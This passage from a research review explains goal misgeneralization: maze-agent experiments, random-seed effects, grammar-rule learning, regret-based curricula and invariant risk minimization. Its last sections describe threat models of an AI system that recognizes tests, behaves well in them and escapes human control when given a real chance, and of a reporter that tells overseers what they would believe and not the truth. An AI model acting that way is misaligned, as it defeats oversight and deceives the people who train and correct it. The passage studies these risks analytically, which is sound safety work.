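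The full model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents together. Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero for a perfect prediction. The model's average was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all outcomes as equally likely. Scores fitted separately to each agent's own choices reached 0.092, the best possible for any model of this type. The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 79% of the clearer cases when the comparison ignored episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

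A version that used only the last stage of training did much worse, at 0.204, so an agent's earlier training also matters. A version that included both stages but not their order reached 0.153, almost as good as the full model. Order has a real effect but accounts for little of the overall variation between agents.

As a stricter test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, then used it to predict agents with two. Its mismatch on the two-stage agents was 0.185, about half that of treating all outcomes as equally likely, so the model can extrapolate from simple training histories to slightly longer ones. It is unknown whether the model would work outside these mazes. All the agents used the same algorithm and a convolutional network, a type designed for images. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which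 suits colored shapes but perhaps not more complicated goals. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, with a single random seed.

### The same training with different seeds

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to examine the choice between the red line and the yellow gem. They found that changing only the random seed can change an agent's preference. The seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on.

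They also found a problem with the original experiment. The program shrinks each image of the maze from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear completely about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. Even when the objects stayed visible, they were often just a few colored pixels. An agent that "preferred" the yellow gem may often have had no red line to choose. This may partly explain why agents chose by color in that experiment but usually by shape in Brown and Young's, where every object filled a 16-by-16-pixel square.

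Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. This also cut training time from 40 hours to 40 minutes per run on a graphics processor, so they could repeat the experiment many times. Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their seeds, still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Several had no preference, though they navigated just as well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

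The explanation seems to be how computers store color. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel or both, and all three work equally well in training. But on a black background, a red line is invisible in the green channel, while a yellow gem shows up clearly. An agent that relies on the green channel will therefore go to the gem, even if it has no general preference for color over shape.

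To test this, the researchers trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favored green over red also tended to favor the yellow gem over the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so the choice of channel explains much of the behavior but not all. In another experiment, the training line was pure red, which left only one channel to use. The researchers expected no misgeneralization and could not explain why the agents split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

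Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A developer who trained one agent would have been very unlikely to see this behavior, and one who did might have mistaken it for the normal effect of the training. For the same reason, any single agent in Brown and Young's study is weak evidence about the effects of its particular training history. The study's general patterns are stronger evidence because they average over many agents with similar histories.

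### Two grammar rules that fit the same sentences

Linguists have studied a similar ambiguity for decades. To turn "The dog can chase the cats that will run" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. Someone who knew only sentences like this could have learned either a linear rule (move the first auxiliary verb) or a hierarchical rule (move the auxiliary of the main clause). For "The dog that will run can chase the cats", the hierarchical rule gives the correct question, "Can the dog that will run chase the cats?", while the linear rule gives "Will the dog that run can chase the cats?"

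The experiment has the same structure as the coin game, although a grammar rule is not a goal. Researchers train a network on sentences that fit both the hierarchical rule and the linear rule, then test it on sentences that fit only the hierarchical rule. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, so the result is easy to interpret. The networks are also small enough to retrain many times.

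Early results suggested that a network's design determined which rule it learned. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) compared several designs on question formation and a second task. Many details affected which rule the networks learned, including some not obviously related to grammar, but only networks with a built-in tree structure consistently favored the hierarchical rule.

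The training objective matters too. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on five tasks with up to five objectives. One was language modeling, in which the network has to predict every word of the original sentence as well as the question. Another required it to produce only the question. Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly on sentences like those in training, but only language modeling led to good results on the decisive sentences in all five tasks. On English question formation, networks trained with language modeling averaged about 75% on those sentences over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100%.

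The length of training also affected the result. The networks mastered the ambiguous sentences early but began to follow the hierarchical rule only much later. After 15,000 of the 300,000 training steps, one network scored 30% on the decisive sentences. Ahuja and colleagues then switched off some of its parts, called attention heads, without changing the rest. Removing one set of heads left a smaller network that scored 100%, and removing another set left one that scored 0% but still handled the training sentences perfectly. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it had not simply created the two rules. Both rules remained present for most of the training, while the whole network's behavior moved toward the hierarchical one.

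At least in these networks, then, ambiguous training did not select one rule and discard the other. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule. A network trained on ambiguous data can also score 100% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so a perfect score doesn't show that the network has no such part.

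The networks in these experiments practice copying statements unchanged as well as forming questions. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced much of the outcome to the copied statements. Copying a sentence never shows which auxiliary to move, so these statements can include kinds of sentence that the questions must leave out. An important kind is the center-embedded sentence, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in "The dog that will run can chase the cats".

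Qin and colleagues trained 50 networks, each with a different random seed, on each of several mixtures. When none of the copied sentences were center-embedded, no network learned the hierarchical rule, but when all of them were, the networks strongly favored it. All the networks scored 100% on ordinary test questions. According to the researchers, the nearest noun in a center-embedded sentence is a poor guide to the verb, so a network that has to predict such sentences benefits from representing their structure, and it then uses that structure for questions as well.

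With mixed data, the random seed could determine which rule a network learned. Some runs kept switching between the rules during training, while their scores on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The runs that settled scored either 100% or 0% on questions that distinguish the rules, so the average over seeds describes almost none of the networks. The variety of sentence structures among the center-embedded statements also mattered. With fewer than 5 structures, the networks memorized the ones they had seen. With between 5 and 20, they tended to be unstable, and with at least 50, they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

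Ordinary text doesn't necessarily lead to the hierarchical rule either. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026), models trained on 10 million words from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children, tend to follow the linear rule. This suggests their inductive bias differs from humans'.

In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model can carry a preference for the hierarchical rule from one language to another. They trained small models on Wikipedia text and tried to remove all evidence for that rule by filtering out sentences with a noun between subject and verb or with deeply nested clauses. They then tested whether the models preferred "the dogs near the donkey play" to "the dogs near the donkey plays", which a model that goes by the nearest noun would choose.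 Models trained on this ambiguous text alone had an accuracy between 51.1% and 56.0%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

Other models first read text in English, German, Russian or Japanese that did contain such evidence, and then read the ambiguous English text. This raised their accuracy in English by 5.5 percentage points when the earlier language was also English, but by only 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. When the researchers gave the second stage a separate vocabulary, so that the same English word had a different code in each stage, the gain from English to English fell to 0.8 points. As in Brown and Young's mazes, earlier training influenced how a network resolved a later ambiguity, but here the influence was weak and depended on the two stages sharing words. The researchers kept most of the network fixed during the second stage, so ordinary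 training could give a different result.

### Do networks favor simple goals?

A popular explanation is that networks learn the simplest goal that works. The 2022 post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that a simple goal pins down fewer of a network's parameters than a complicated one, so more settings of the remaining parameters are compatible with it. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, and a training algorithm is more likely to run into the surface. The post presents this as a guess, without an experiment. Elliott and colleagues' result makes a related idea precise for an idealized learner.

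It is hard to say in advance which goal is simpler for a given network. The post compares "go to the end of the level" with the longer "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", but the intended goal was just to get the coin, which takes no more words than going to the end. A better reason to expect agents to learn the proxy is that they can go right without recognizing coins. Similarly, Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents had several ways of finding the yellow line, even though "find the yellow line" sounds like one goal, and a person looking at the screen would not notice the differences.

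Which rule is simpler also depends on what else the network has to learn. The linear rule seems simpler if the task is only to choose which word to move. But Ahuja and colleagues argue that for a network that has to predict whole sentences, one hierarchical grammar can be simpler than a separate linear rule for each connection between words. They tested this by scoring grammars of both types on how well they fit the training sentences and how compact they were. Transformers tended to follow the hierarchical rule when the hierarchical grammar scored better, and failed to generalize hierarchically in a case where the linear grammar scored better. This supports a preference for simplicity, but the evidence is correlational, and the test required writing down the competing grammars, which nobody can yet do for the goals of a large language model.

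A reader of the 2022 post objected that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the simplicity of the final result. An experiment by Shah and colleagues fits either view. Their agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. It first learned to chop as fast as possible and destroyed nearly all the trees, and only later learned to leave enough standing. Simplicity could explain this, because indiscriminate chopping is the simpler behavior. The order of learning could also explain it, because until the agent was skilled enough to run out of trees, chopping faster had always earned it more reward.

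The behavior of Brown and Young's agents is harder to explain by simplicity alone. Crosses were the easiest feature to learn, yet agents trained first on a red diamond learned to value crosses only weakly. Simplicity might still explain why red was enough at that point, but only in combination with the earlier training. Differences between seeds limit the argument further. If two networks with the same design and kind of training data learn opposite rules, a preference for simplicity can at most make one rule more likely.

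### What a developer could predict in advance

A developer who can train many similar agents can predict a good deal about how a new one will behave without looking inside its network. With their model, Brown and Young used agents with one stage of training to predict the choices of agents with two, and the experiments of Qin and colleagues show which mixtures of sentences will make nearly every network follow the same rule. Both predictions depend on having first tested related networks in situations where the goals lead to different behavior.

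Such tests don't need a reward. Brown and Young recorded only which object an agent reached, so a developer could run a similar test in levels that they can build but not score. It would show what the agent tends to do there, but not whether that is right. If the developer can't build the levels, they have to predict the agent's behavior from other levels or other systems. The two maze studies conflict over color and shape, which shows how unreliable such predictions can be. Details such as an object's size in pixels may change the result.

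The developer also has to think of the right alternative goals. A test with a red line and a yellow gem can separate color from shape, but someone has to try other colors to find out that an agent relies on the green channel. In the coin game, distinguishing going right from going to the wall required a permeable wall.

When the random seed affects which goal an agent learns, a forecast can only give probabilities. If one training run in 512 produces an unusual goal, a developer who trains 100 agents has an 18% chance of seeing at least one example. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that training the largest models this many times is not feasible. Developers of these models can test the model they have trained, but they can't assume that the results still apply if they train it again from scratch.

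## What adversarial choice of training levels can and cannot do

A developer who notices that the coin is always at the far right can move it in some of the training levels. Langosco and colleagues found that moving it in just 2% of them made a large difference, and that moving it more often helped further. Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move instead of how often. When they placed it at random within the last 20% of every level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere, even though it had never seen one in the first 80% during training.

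So the training levels don't have to cover every place the coin might be in deployment. But some tasks need more variation than others. The mouse, for example, kept going to the corner until the cheese's position varied widely.

Both remedies also depend on someone noticing what needs to vary. Shah and colleagues call this a core difficulty and point out that developers often miss relevant variation even in simple image classification. For example, one system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. An automatic search for levels in which the agent does badly could find such gaps without anyone first guessing the proxy goal.

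### Training on the levels with the highest regret

Minimax regret training sets up a contest between the agent and an adversary, a program that chooses the training levels. The adversary looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest, the agent trains on them, and the adversary searches again. In symbols, the aim is a policy π that achieves

min_π max_Λ G(π, Λ)

where Λ is a distribution of levels and G(π, Λ) is the policy's average regret on it.

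In the five-cell corridor, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 1 when the coin is in cell 2, so the adversary chooses that level. Training there teaches the agent to go left. If it now goes left everywhere, its regret is 1 with the coin in cell 4 and 0.9 with the coin in cell 5, so the adversary switches to cell 4. The agent can stop this switching only by taking the coin's position into account, which brings its regret to zero in every level.

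Choosing the levels where the agent earns the least goes wrong when some levels are impossible. If a wall cuts the cheese off from the mouse, every policy earns nothing, and training there teaches the agent nothing. The regret is zero, because even the best policy earns nothing. In one of their mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried adversaries that minimized return. For most training distributions, about 80% of the levels these adversaries stored were impossible, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels. The agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. Adversaries that maximized regret quickly discarded the impossible levels.

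### What the guarantee covers

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest any policy can achieve, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible under the intended goal. This holds for any distribution of deployment levels. The share of distinguishing levels in the original training distribution doesn't matter, because the adversary can choose any level in the level space.

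The proof is short. Since the policy sees the level, one policy can combine the best behavior for each level and have zero regret everywhere. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on the worst distribution of levels. The deployment distribution can't be worse than the worst one, so

G(π, Λ_deploy) ≤ max_Λ G(π, Λ) ≤ ε

When ε is 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.01 in deployment. In the earlier example of ordinary training with the same ε, a policy could lose more than 0.45.

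This comparison is too favorable to minimax regret, because a given ε is much harder to achieve for worst-case regret than for average regret. Failing completely on one level in a million hardly affects a policy's average regret, but its worst-case regret can be 1. The theorem guarantees good behavior from a policy that meets this stricter requirement, but doesn't show that a real algorithm will find one. The guarantee is also weaker if the adversary is imperfect. If the levels it finds always produce a regret within η of the worst, the possible loss in deployment rises to ε + η.

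Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. Another training method might find such a policy, but that policy would also satisfy the minimax regret criterion.

The guarantee covers only deployment levels in the space that the adversary searches. The reward must also be correct in the levels the adversary finds, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the reward function mistakenly rewarded the agent for running past the coin in a few rare levels, an agent that took the coin there would appear to have high regret. The adversary would then keep choosing those levels until the agent learned to run past the coin.

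Another problem arises when the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose the coin is in cell 2 or cell 4 of the corridor, but the agent can't see which. If it starts in the wrong direction, it reaches the coin on its third move, for a return of 0.81 instead of 1. The policy with the lowest worst-case regret picks its first direction at random, which gives an average regret of 0.095 in each level. If the coin is always in cell 2 in deployment, going left would be optimal, but minimax regret still selects the random policy.

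Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe how, once the agent's regret is as low as the guarantee requires in every level, the adversary samples only levels where the agent can't improve. They propose a refined objective, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar refinement could also close the gap in their guarantee.

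### Three ways of choosing levels

Nobody can run the ideal adversary on a complicated task, because it would have to search every level and know the best possible return in each. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two practical approximations with ordinary training. All three methods use the same type of network and learning algorithm (PPO) and differ only in how they choose levels.

Domain randomization is the ordinary method. In each round, a program generates a new batch of levels from a fixed training distribution, the agent plays them, and PPO updates the policy. This maximizes average return, so Theorem 1 applies.

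Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two thirds of the rounds, it draws new levels from the training distribution, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the agent's regret on each one. The levels with the highest estimates stay in the store. In the remaining rounds, the agent trains on stored levels, mostly those with high regret, and PLR⊥ updates their estimates.

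ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) does the same but also edits levels. After each training round, it makes 12 small random changes to each level the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the starting point, and keeps the new versions that produce high regret. This can turn one useful level into many similar ones.

Both adversarial methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The "max-latest" estimator takes the highest return achieved so far in that level and subtracts the current policy's average return to estimate regret. It works in any environment, but it underestimates regret if the agent has never done well in the level.

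The "oracle-latest" estimator uses the true maximum instead. In a maze with one piece of cheese, the program finds the shortest path. In a maze with keys and chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting them. Computing the true maximum is feasible only because the mazes are simple. Abdel Sadek and colleagues included this estimator to simulate a better one than is available in practice.

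### How many distinguishing levels the agents needed

The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, and in Cheese on a Dish, it is usually on a dish. Keys and Chests usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. In those levels, an agent that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting keys.

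The researchers varied α, the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution, from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. The last column shows roughly how large α had to be before agents trained with domain randomization pursued the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | α needed by domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
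| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys as well | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In distinguishing levels they earned little of the intended reward but did well on the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal.

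In Cheese in the Corner, both adversarial methods succeeded with either estimator when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some combinations needed even fewer. The adversary found the rare levels and used them much more often than they occurred in the training distribution. ACCEL with exact regret did best, staying robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested. The reported settings imply that domain randomization generates about 1.6 million levels in a run on either of the two cheese mazes, so at the smallest α only about 16 of them would distinguish the goals. PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimator was the least robust of the adversarial methods.

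Every method except ACCEL with exact regret had some difficulty as the share of distinguishing levels fell, although in principle the share should not matter to the adversary. The difficulty arises because a program that samples its levels from the training distribution first has to come across a useful one. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one Cheese in the Corner maze, they also found "blind spots" where some agents failed despite succeeding on average. Agents trained with better methods generally had fewer blind spots.

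The thresholds in the table depend on the details of the mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish easy to notice by including its position six times in what the agent sees and the cheese's position only once. When they included each position once, even domain randomization was somewhat robust with few distinguishing levels. Each additional copy of the dish's position made domain randomization more likely to fail but had little effect on the adversarial methods. A developer therefore can't use the 2% from the coin game or the 10% from two of these mazes to predict what share of distinguishing levels another task will need.

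Longer training can partly replace a better choice of levels. In Cheese on a Dish with α at 0.001, domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training continued beyond the usual 200 million steps. At smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not make it perform as well as most adversarial methods did after 200 million. The adversarial methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps, because the agent also has to play some levels only so that the program can score them, but this adds much less time than training for seven times as many steps.

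Distinguishing levels also differ in how much they help. In another version of Cheese in the Corner, the cheese in these levels was always within a square region around the corner. Domain randomization failed for every size of region. The adversarial methods again used distinguishing levels more often, and in some cases this was enough for the agent to find cheese anywhere in the maze.

### When the estimate of regret is wrong

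In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization. The adversary chose distinguishing levels no more often than they occurred in the training distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to biased estimates of regret.

Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level, but spends so long collecting keys that it opens only one. Its true regret is close to 2. But if it has never opened more than one chest there, the best return on record is about 1, the same as its current return, so the estimated regret is about zero. An agent is unlikely to open all three by chance when chests are rare, so the estimate is too low on exactly the levels that would correct the agent's behavior. ACCEL's level editing seems to have made this worse, because it could produce many copies of levels that the estimator had wrongly scored highly.

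Several recent methods for choosing tasks share this weakness. *Frontier Learning* (2026) applies regret to training language models on reasoning problems. If a model solves a problem in s of n attempts, the estimated regret is 1 − s/n when s is at least 1, and zero when s is 0. For example, two correct answers in eight attempts give a regret of 0.75. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a score called learnability, which is higher for levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. A common version is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, which is also zero for a level the agent never solves.

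These scores make sense when an agent fails because a level is too hard, since a program should not waste training on impossible levels. But an agent can also fail every time because it is pursuing the wrong goal. If an agent in the corridor always goes right, its success rate with the coin in cell 2 is zero, and so is the score, although the solution is a single step to the left. Such methods can correct a proxy goal only if the agent sometimes departs from it during training.

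One alternative is to train another agent to find out what is possible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods of this type. PAIRED trains a rival agent and estimates regret as the difference between the two agents' returns. FARR trains a policy for each level it wants to score, which takes a lot of compute when learning requires many attempts. The extra compute could be worthwhile for goal misgeneralization. A rival that trains on the same ambiguous levels might learn the same proxy goal, but an agent trained only with the coin in cell 2 can earn a reward only by getting the coin.

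Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a cheaper estimate based on the critic's predictions of future reward. Let V(s) be the return that the current policy can expect from state s. If the environment contains no randomness and V is accurate, then for any step t of a recorded run,

regret ≥ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗV(sₜ) − V(s₀)

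The inequality holds because a better policy could repeat the first t steps of that run and then continue as the current policy would. Suppose the agent's expected return is 0.2 at the start, but after three unrewarded steps it happens to reach a place where its expected return is 0.8. With γ at 0.9, that 0.8 discounts to about 0.58 at the start, so the regret there is at least 0.58 − 0.2 = 0.38, even if the agent earns nothing for the rest of the run.

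The estimator, called maximised negative advantage, averages conservative versions of this bound over the run. A critic can overestimate the value of an impossible level, so the estimator gives a level a score of zero if the agent has never solved it.

Mead and colleagues tested the new estimator in mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the way to the goal, so the agent must first find a key. Few randomly generated mazes require the key. Prioritized level replay did extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key when it used either of two older estimators. With the new estimator, it did better than the other existing methods they tried.

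Those experiments measured whether agents could learn a difficult skill, and goal misgeneralization may be harder to detect this way. If the critic has learned a proxy goal, as it did in the coin game, it may estimate little room for improvement in an agent that pursues a similar goal. It is an open question whether the new estimator would have helped ACCEL in Keys and Chests.

Other researchers are also looking for better ways to score levels. *PACE* (2026) makes a trial update to the policy after a run through a new level, scores the level by the resulting change in the policy's parameters, and discards the update. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls wrong estimates of regret "a fundamental challenge" for this kind of training. Imperfect scores can still be useful for teaching skills. In simulated driving, *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports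 that prioritized level replay reached a 99% success rate in test scenarios a billion steps earlier than domain randomization, and cut the training time by 77%.

### When no training level distinguishes the goals

When α is zero, prioritized level replay can't help. It can train on a rare level thousands of times, but only after drawing that level from the training distribution. If every maze it draws has the cheese in the corner, it has no other kind of maze to replay.

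ACCEL can do better than replay, depending on which edits it is allowed to make. In the main experiments with Cheese in the Corner, it could change the walls and the mouse's starting point but not the position of the cheese. These edits can make many versions of a distinguishing level, but they can't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so with α at zero, ACCEL was as limited as replay.

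Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried edits that could move the cheese. In one version, every edit repositioned the cheese, placing it at random with probability α and in the corner otherwise. This did worse than never moving the cheese, because when the adversary edited a distinguishing level it had found, the cheese usually went back to the corner.

In another version, the final edit always moved the cheese to a random position, regardless of α. With both estimators, the adversary's store then filled with distinguishing levels even when the training distribution contained none. The researchers conclude that ACCEL can prevent goal misgeneralization when α is zero if its edits can introduce distinguishing levels.

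The missing information came from the people who wrote the edits and from a reward function that could score the new levels correctly. These people had to allow the cheese to move, but they did not need to know that the agent would confuse the cheese with the corner. This is an advantage over adding distinguishing levels by hand, because a developer can list the things a program can change and use the adversary to find which of them matter. In the coin game, random edits to the coin's position would have exposed the problem even if nobody had thought of "go right" as a possible goal.

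More powerful generators can search a larger set of levels. Mead and colleagues trained one that builds a maze piece by piece as the agent explores it. In mazes of 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 squares, it did much better than replay or ACCEL, which relied on random generation to produce mazes that required the key. It also took about four times as long to train.

*COvolve* (2026) uses a language model to propose changes to an environment and keeps the version in which the current agents do worst. The language model might propose changes that a developer would leave out. But because this method selects for low return, it also favors impossible environments unless something else rules them out.

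Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect this approach to improve as AI systems do, because more capable adversaries should be better at finding or creating rare situations with high regret. That argument does not apply when the adversary cannot produce such situations, as in the simulator that can only place coins in cell 5. Such cases may need other assumptions, and for these they point to research on agents that can ask an expert what to do.

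## Why some ambiguity survives any curriculum

A curriculum determines which levels an agent trains on, how often and in what order. An ideal curriculum would include every level the developer can build and score in which an agent earns less reward by pursuing a proxy goal than by pursuing the intended one. But some proxy goals differ from the intended goal only in situations the developer can't build or can't score. For example, an agent that aims to please whatever assigns the reward loses no reward in any scored level.

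### More misleading features than environments

Even a developer who can build and score every relevant level faces many possible proxy goals, most of which nobody has thought of. Research on classifiers gives an idea of how many environments it could take to rule them out. In that research, an environment is a source of data, such as a hospital. The counterpart of a proxy goal is a spurious feature, such as a ruler beside a skin lesion, which helps predict the right answer in some environments but not all.

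Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, is meant to avoid spurious features by comparing environments. Ordinary training pools all the data and minimizes average error, whereas IRM is designed to find features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. If a ruler is a strong sign of malignancy in one hospital and a weak sign in another, the best way to use it differs between them, so IRM should discard it.

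This can fail if there are too few hospitals. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studied a simple linear model of the data with d_s spurious features. With fewer than d_s + 1 training environments, IRM and its extensions cannot generalize to new ones, according to the summary of that work in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022).

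An example with two spurious features, rulers and brightness, shows where this number comes from. The table gives each feature's average for malignant lesions. Each feature is scaled so that its average for benign lesions is the same number with the opposite sign.

| Hospital | Ruler | Brightness | 0.2 × ruler + 0.4 × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | −2 | 1 | 0 |

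The combination in the last column is equally informative in hospitals A and B, although neither feature is on its own. If the combination also varies by the same amount around its average in both hospitals, a program that has data only from A and B can't distinguish it from a real medical sign, even though it is useless in hospital C. A combination of d_s features has d_s weights, and each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. With d_s environments or fewer, these equations usually have a solution, so at least one misleading combination looks reliable.

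A later method works with far fewer environments. Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) prove in *Iterative Feature Matching* that, in a variant of this model, both IRM and ordinary training fail unless the number of environments grows at least in proportion to d_s. Their own algorithm succeeds with a number that grows with the logarithm of d_s, so going from a thousand spurious features to a million would only about double the number of environments.

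Wang and colleagues reduce the number further. One of their two methods compares averages, as in the table, and needs d_s + 1 environments. The other also uses how much the features vary, and the number of environments it needs doesn't grow with d_s. In the example, the combined score might average 1 in both hospitals but vary more in B, and the second method could use that difference to rule it out. According to a later paper, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), both methods make fewer assumptions about the data than IRM and are guaranteed to reach their best solution, which IRM is not. On three real datasets of images and text, they also improved the accuracy of already trained models in the groups where it was lowest.

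The number of proxies is therefore less of a problem than the 2020 result suggests, at least in linear models. Amin and Singh's method for identifying rewards also needs few environments, which supports this. But all these methods depend on the misleading features changing between environments. If every hospital in the data uses rulers in the same way, a ruler is as invariant as any medical sign, and comparing hospitals can't reveal the problem. Someone has to find a hospital that uses rulers differently, or write a program that varies rulers and everything else it can.

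### Answers that nobody can check

More varied levels help only if the developer can score them. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Its developers train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on situations that people understand well enough to answer the questions correctly themselves.

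Two different reporters would get all these answers right. One reports the information the system has about the diamond. The other predicts what a person looking at the camera images would believe and reports that. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The first reporter will report that the diamond is gone if the system has that information. The second will report that it is still there, because a person looking at the images would think so.

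The developers could stage this theft and train the reporter on the correct answer, since they would know where the diamond was. This would rule out a reporter that imitates an easily fooled person, but not one that imitates a person who knows about the photograph trick. That reporter would still give the wrong answer if a thief used a trick nobody had thought of.

Adding cases that people can't judge reliably makes matters worse. Suppose the developers add 1,000 difficult cases, and the labelers mislabel 100 of them. A reporter that correctly states what happened will agree with 900 of the labels, while one that states what the labelers believe will agree with all 1,000. These cases distinguish the two reporters, but they give more reward to the one that repeats the labelers' mistakes.

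A preference for simple solutions might not help either. Christiano, Cotra and Xu point out that as a system becomes more capable, its knowledge may become harder to translate into human terms, while imitating a person's beliefs doesn't become any harder. At some point, a reporter that imitates a person's beliefs could be simpler than one that translates the system's knowledge.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same barrier in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Developers might be unable to tell whether an AI system is being honest, or to evaluate a large number of complicated actions it takes in a field they don't understand. If they reward lies or cheating they haven't detected, they could give the system bad motives. Carlsmith adds that nobody yet knows which errors in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behavior, and a system that learned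 to cheat on its tasks wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world.

The most direct response is to improve the scoring. Scalable oversight methods help people supervise work they couldn't check unaided, for example by having other AI systems point out its flaws. Each improvement lets the developer score more levels reliably. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether these methods will work well enough. A better curriculum can't replace them, because choosing better levels doesn't improve the scoring.

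### Tests that are too dangerous or too easy to recognize

Sometimes the developer could score the system's behavior in the decisive situation but can't risk creating that situation. Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI system would escape human control if it had a real chance, perhaps by copying itself to computers elsewhere. The company can't test this by giving the system that chance, because if it escaped, people might be unable to correct the mistake.

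Carlsmith considers this the central difficulty in giving AI systems safe motives and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test a system on safe inputs, then rely on its behavior on dangerous ones. As the system becomes more capable, fewer inputs are safe. A system that is very good at hacking, for instance, may be dangerous to run at all on computers with ordinary security.

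Other situations would be harmless, but developers can't create them. Carlsmith's examples include a world in which someone has cured cancer or factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be practically impossible to factor. Developers may also have too few examples of a task to train on it if each attempt takes months or requires very expensive equipment.

A developer could fake the opportunity to escape instead, but the system may notice. According to OpenAI, current models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a system can recognize tests, a policy of behaving well in tests and escaping at the first real opportunity has zero regret in every test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' proof of Theorem 1 used the same construction. More fake opportunities would penalize such a policy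 only if some of them were convincing.

The problem may be manageable. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend wouldn't commit murder if given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance, and notes that engineers landed people on the moon without being able to rehearse the whole mission first. An AI system also doesn't have to behave safely on every dangerous input, only on those it encounters.

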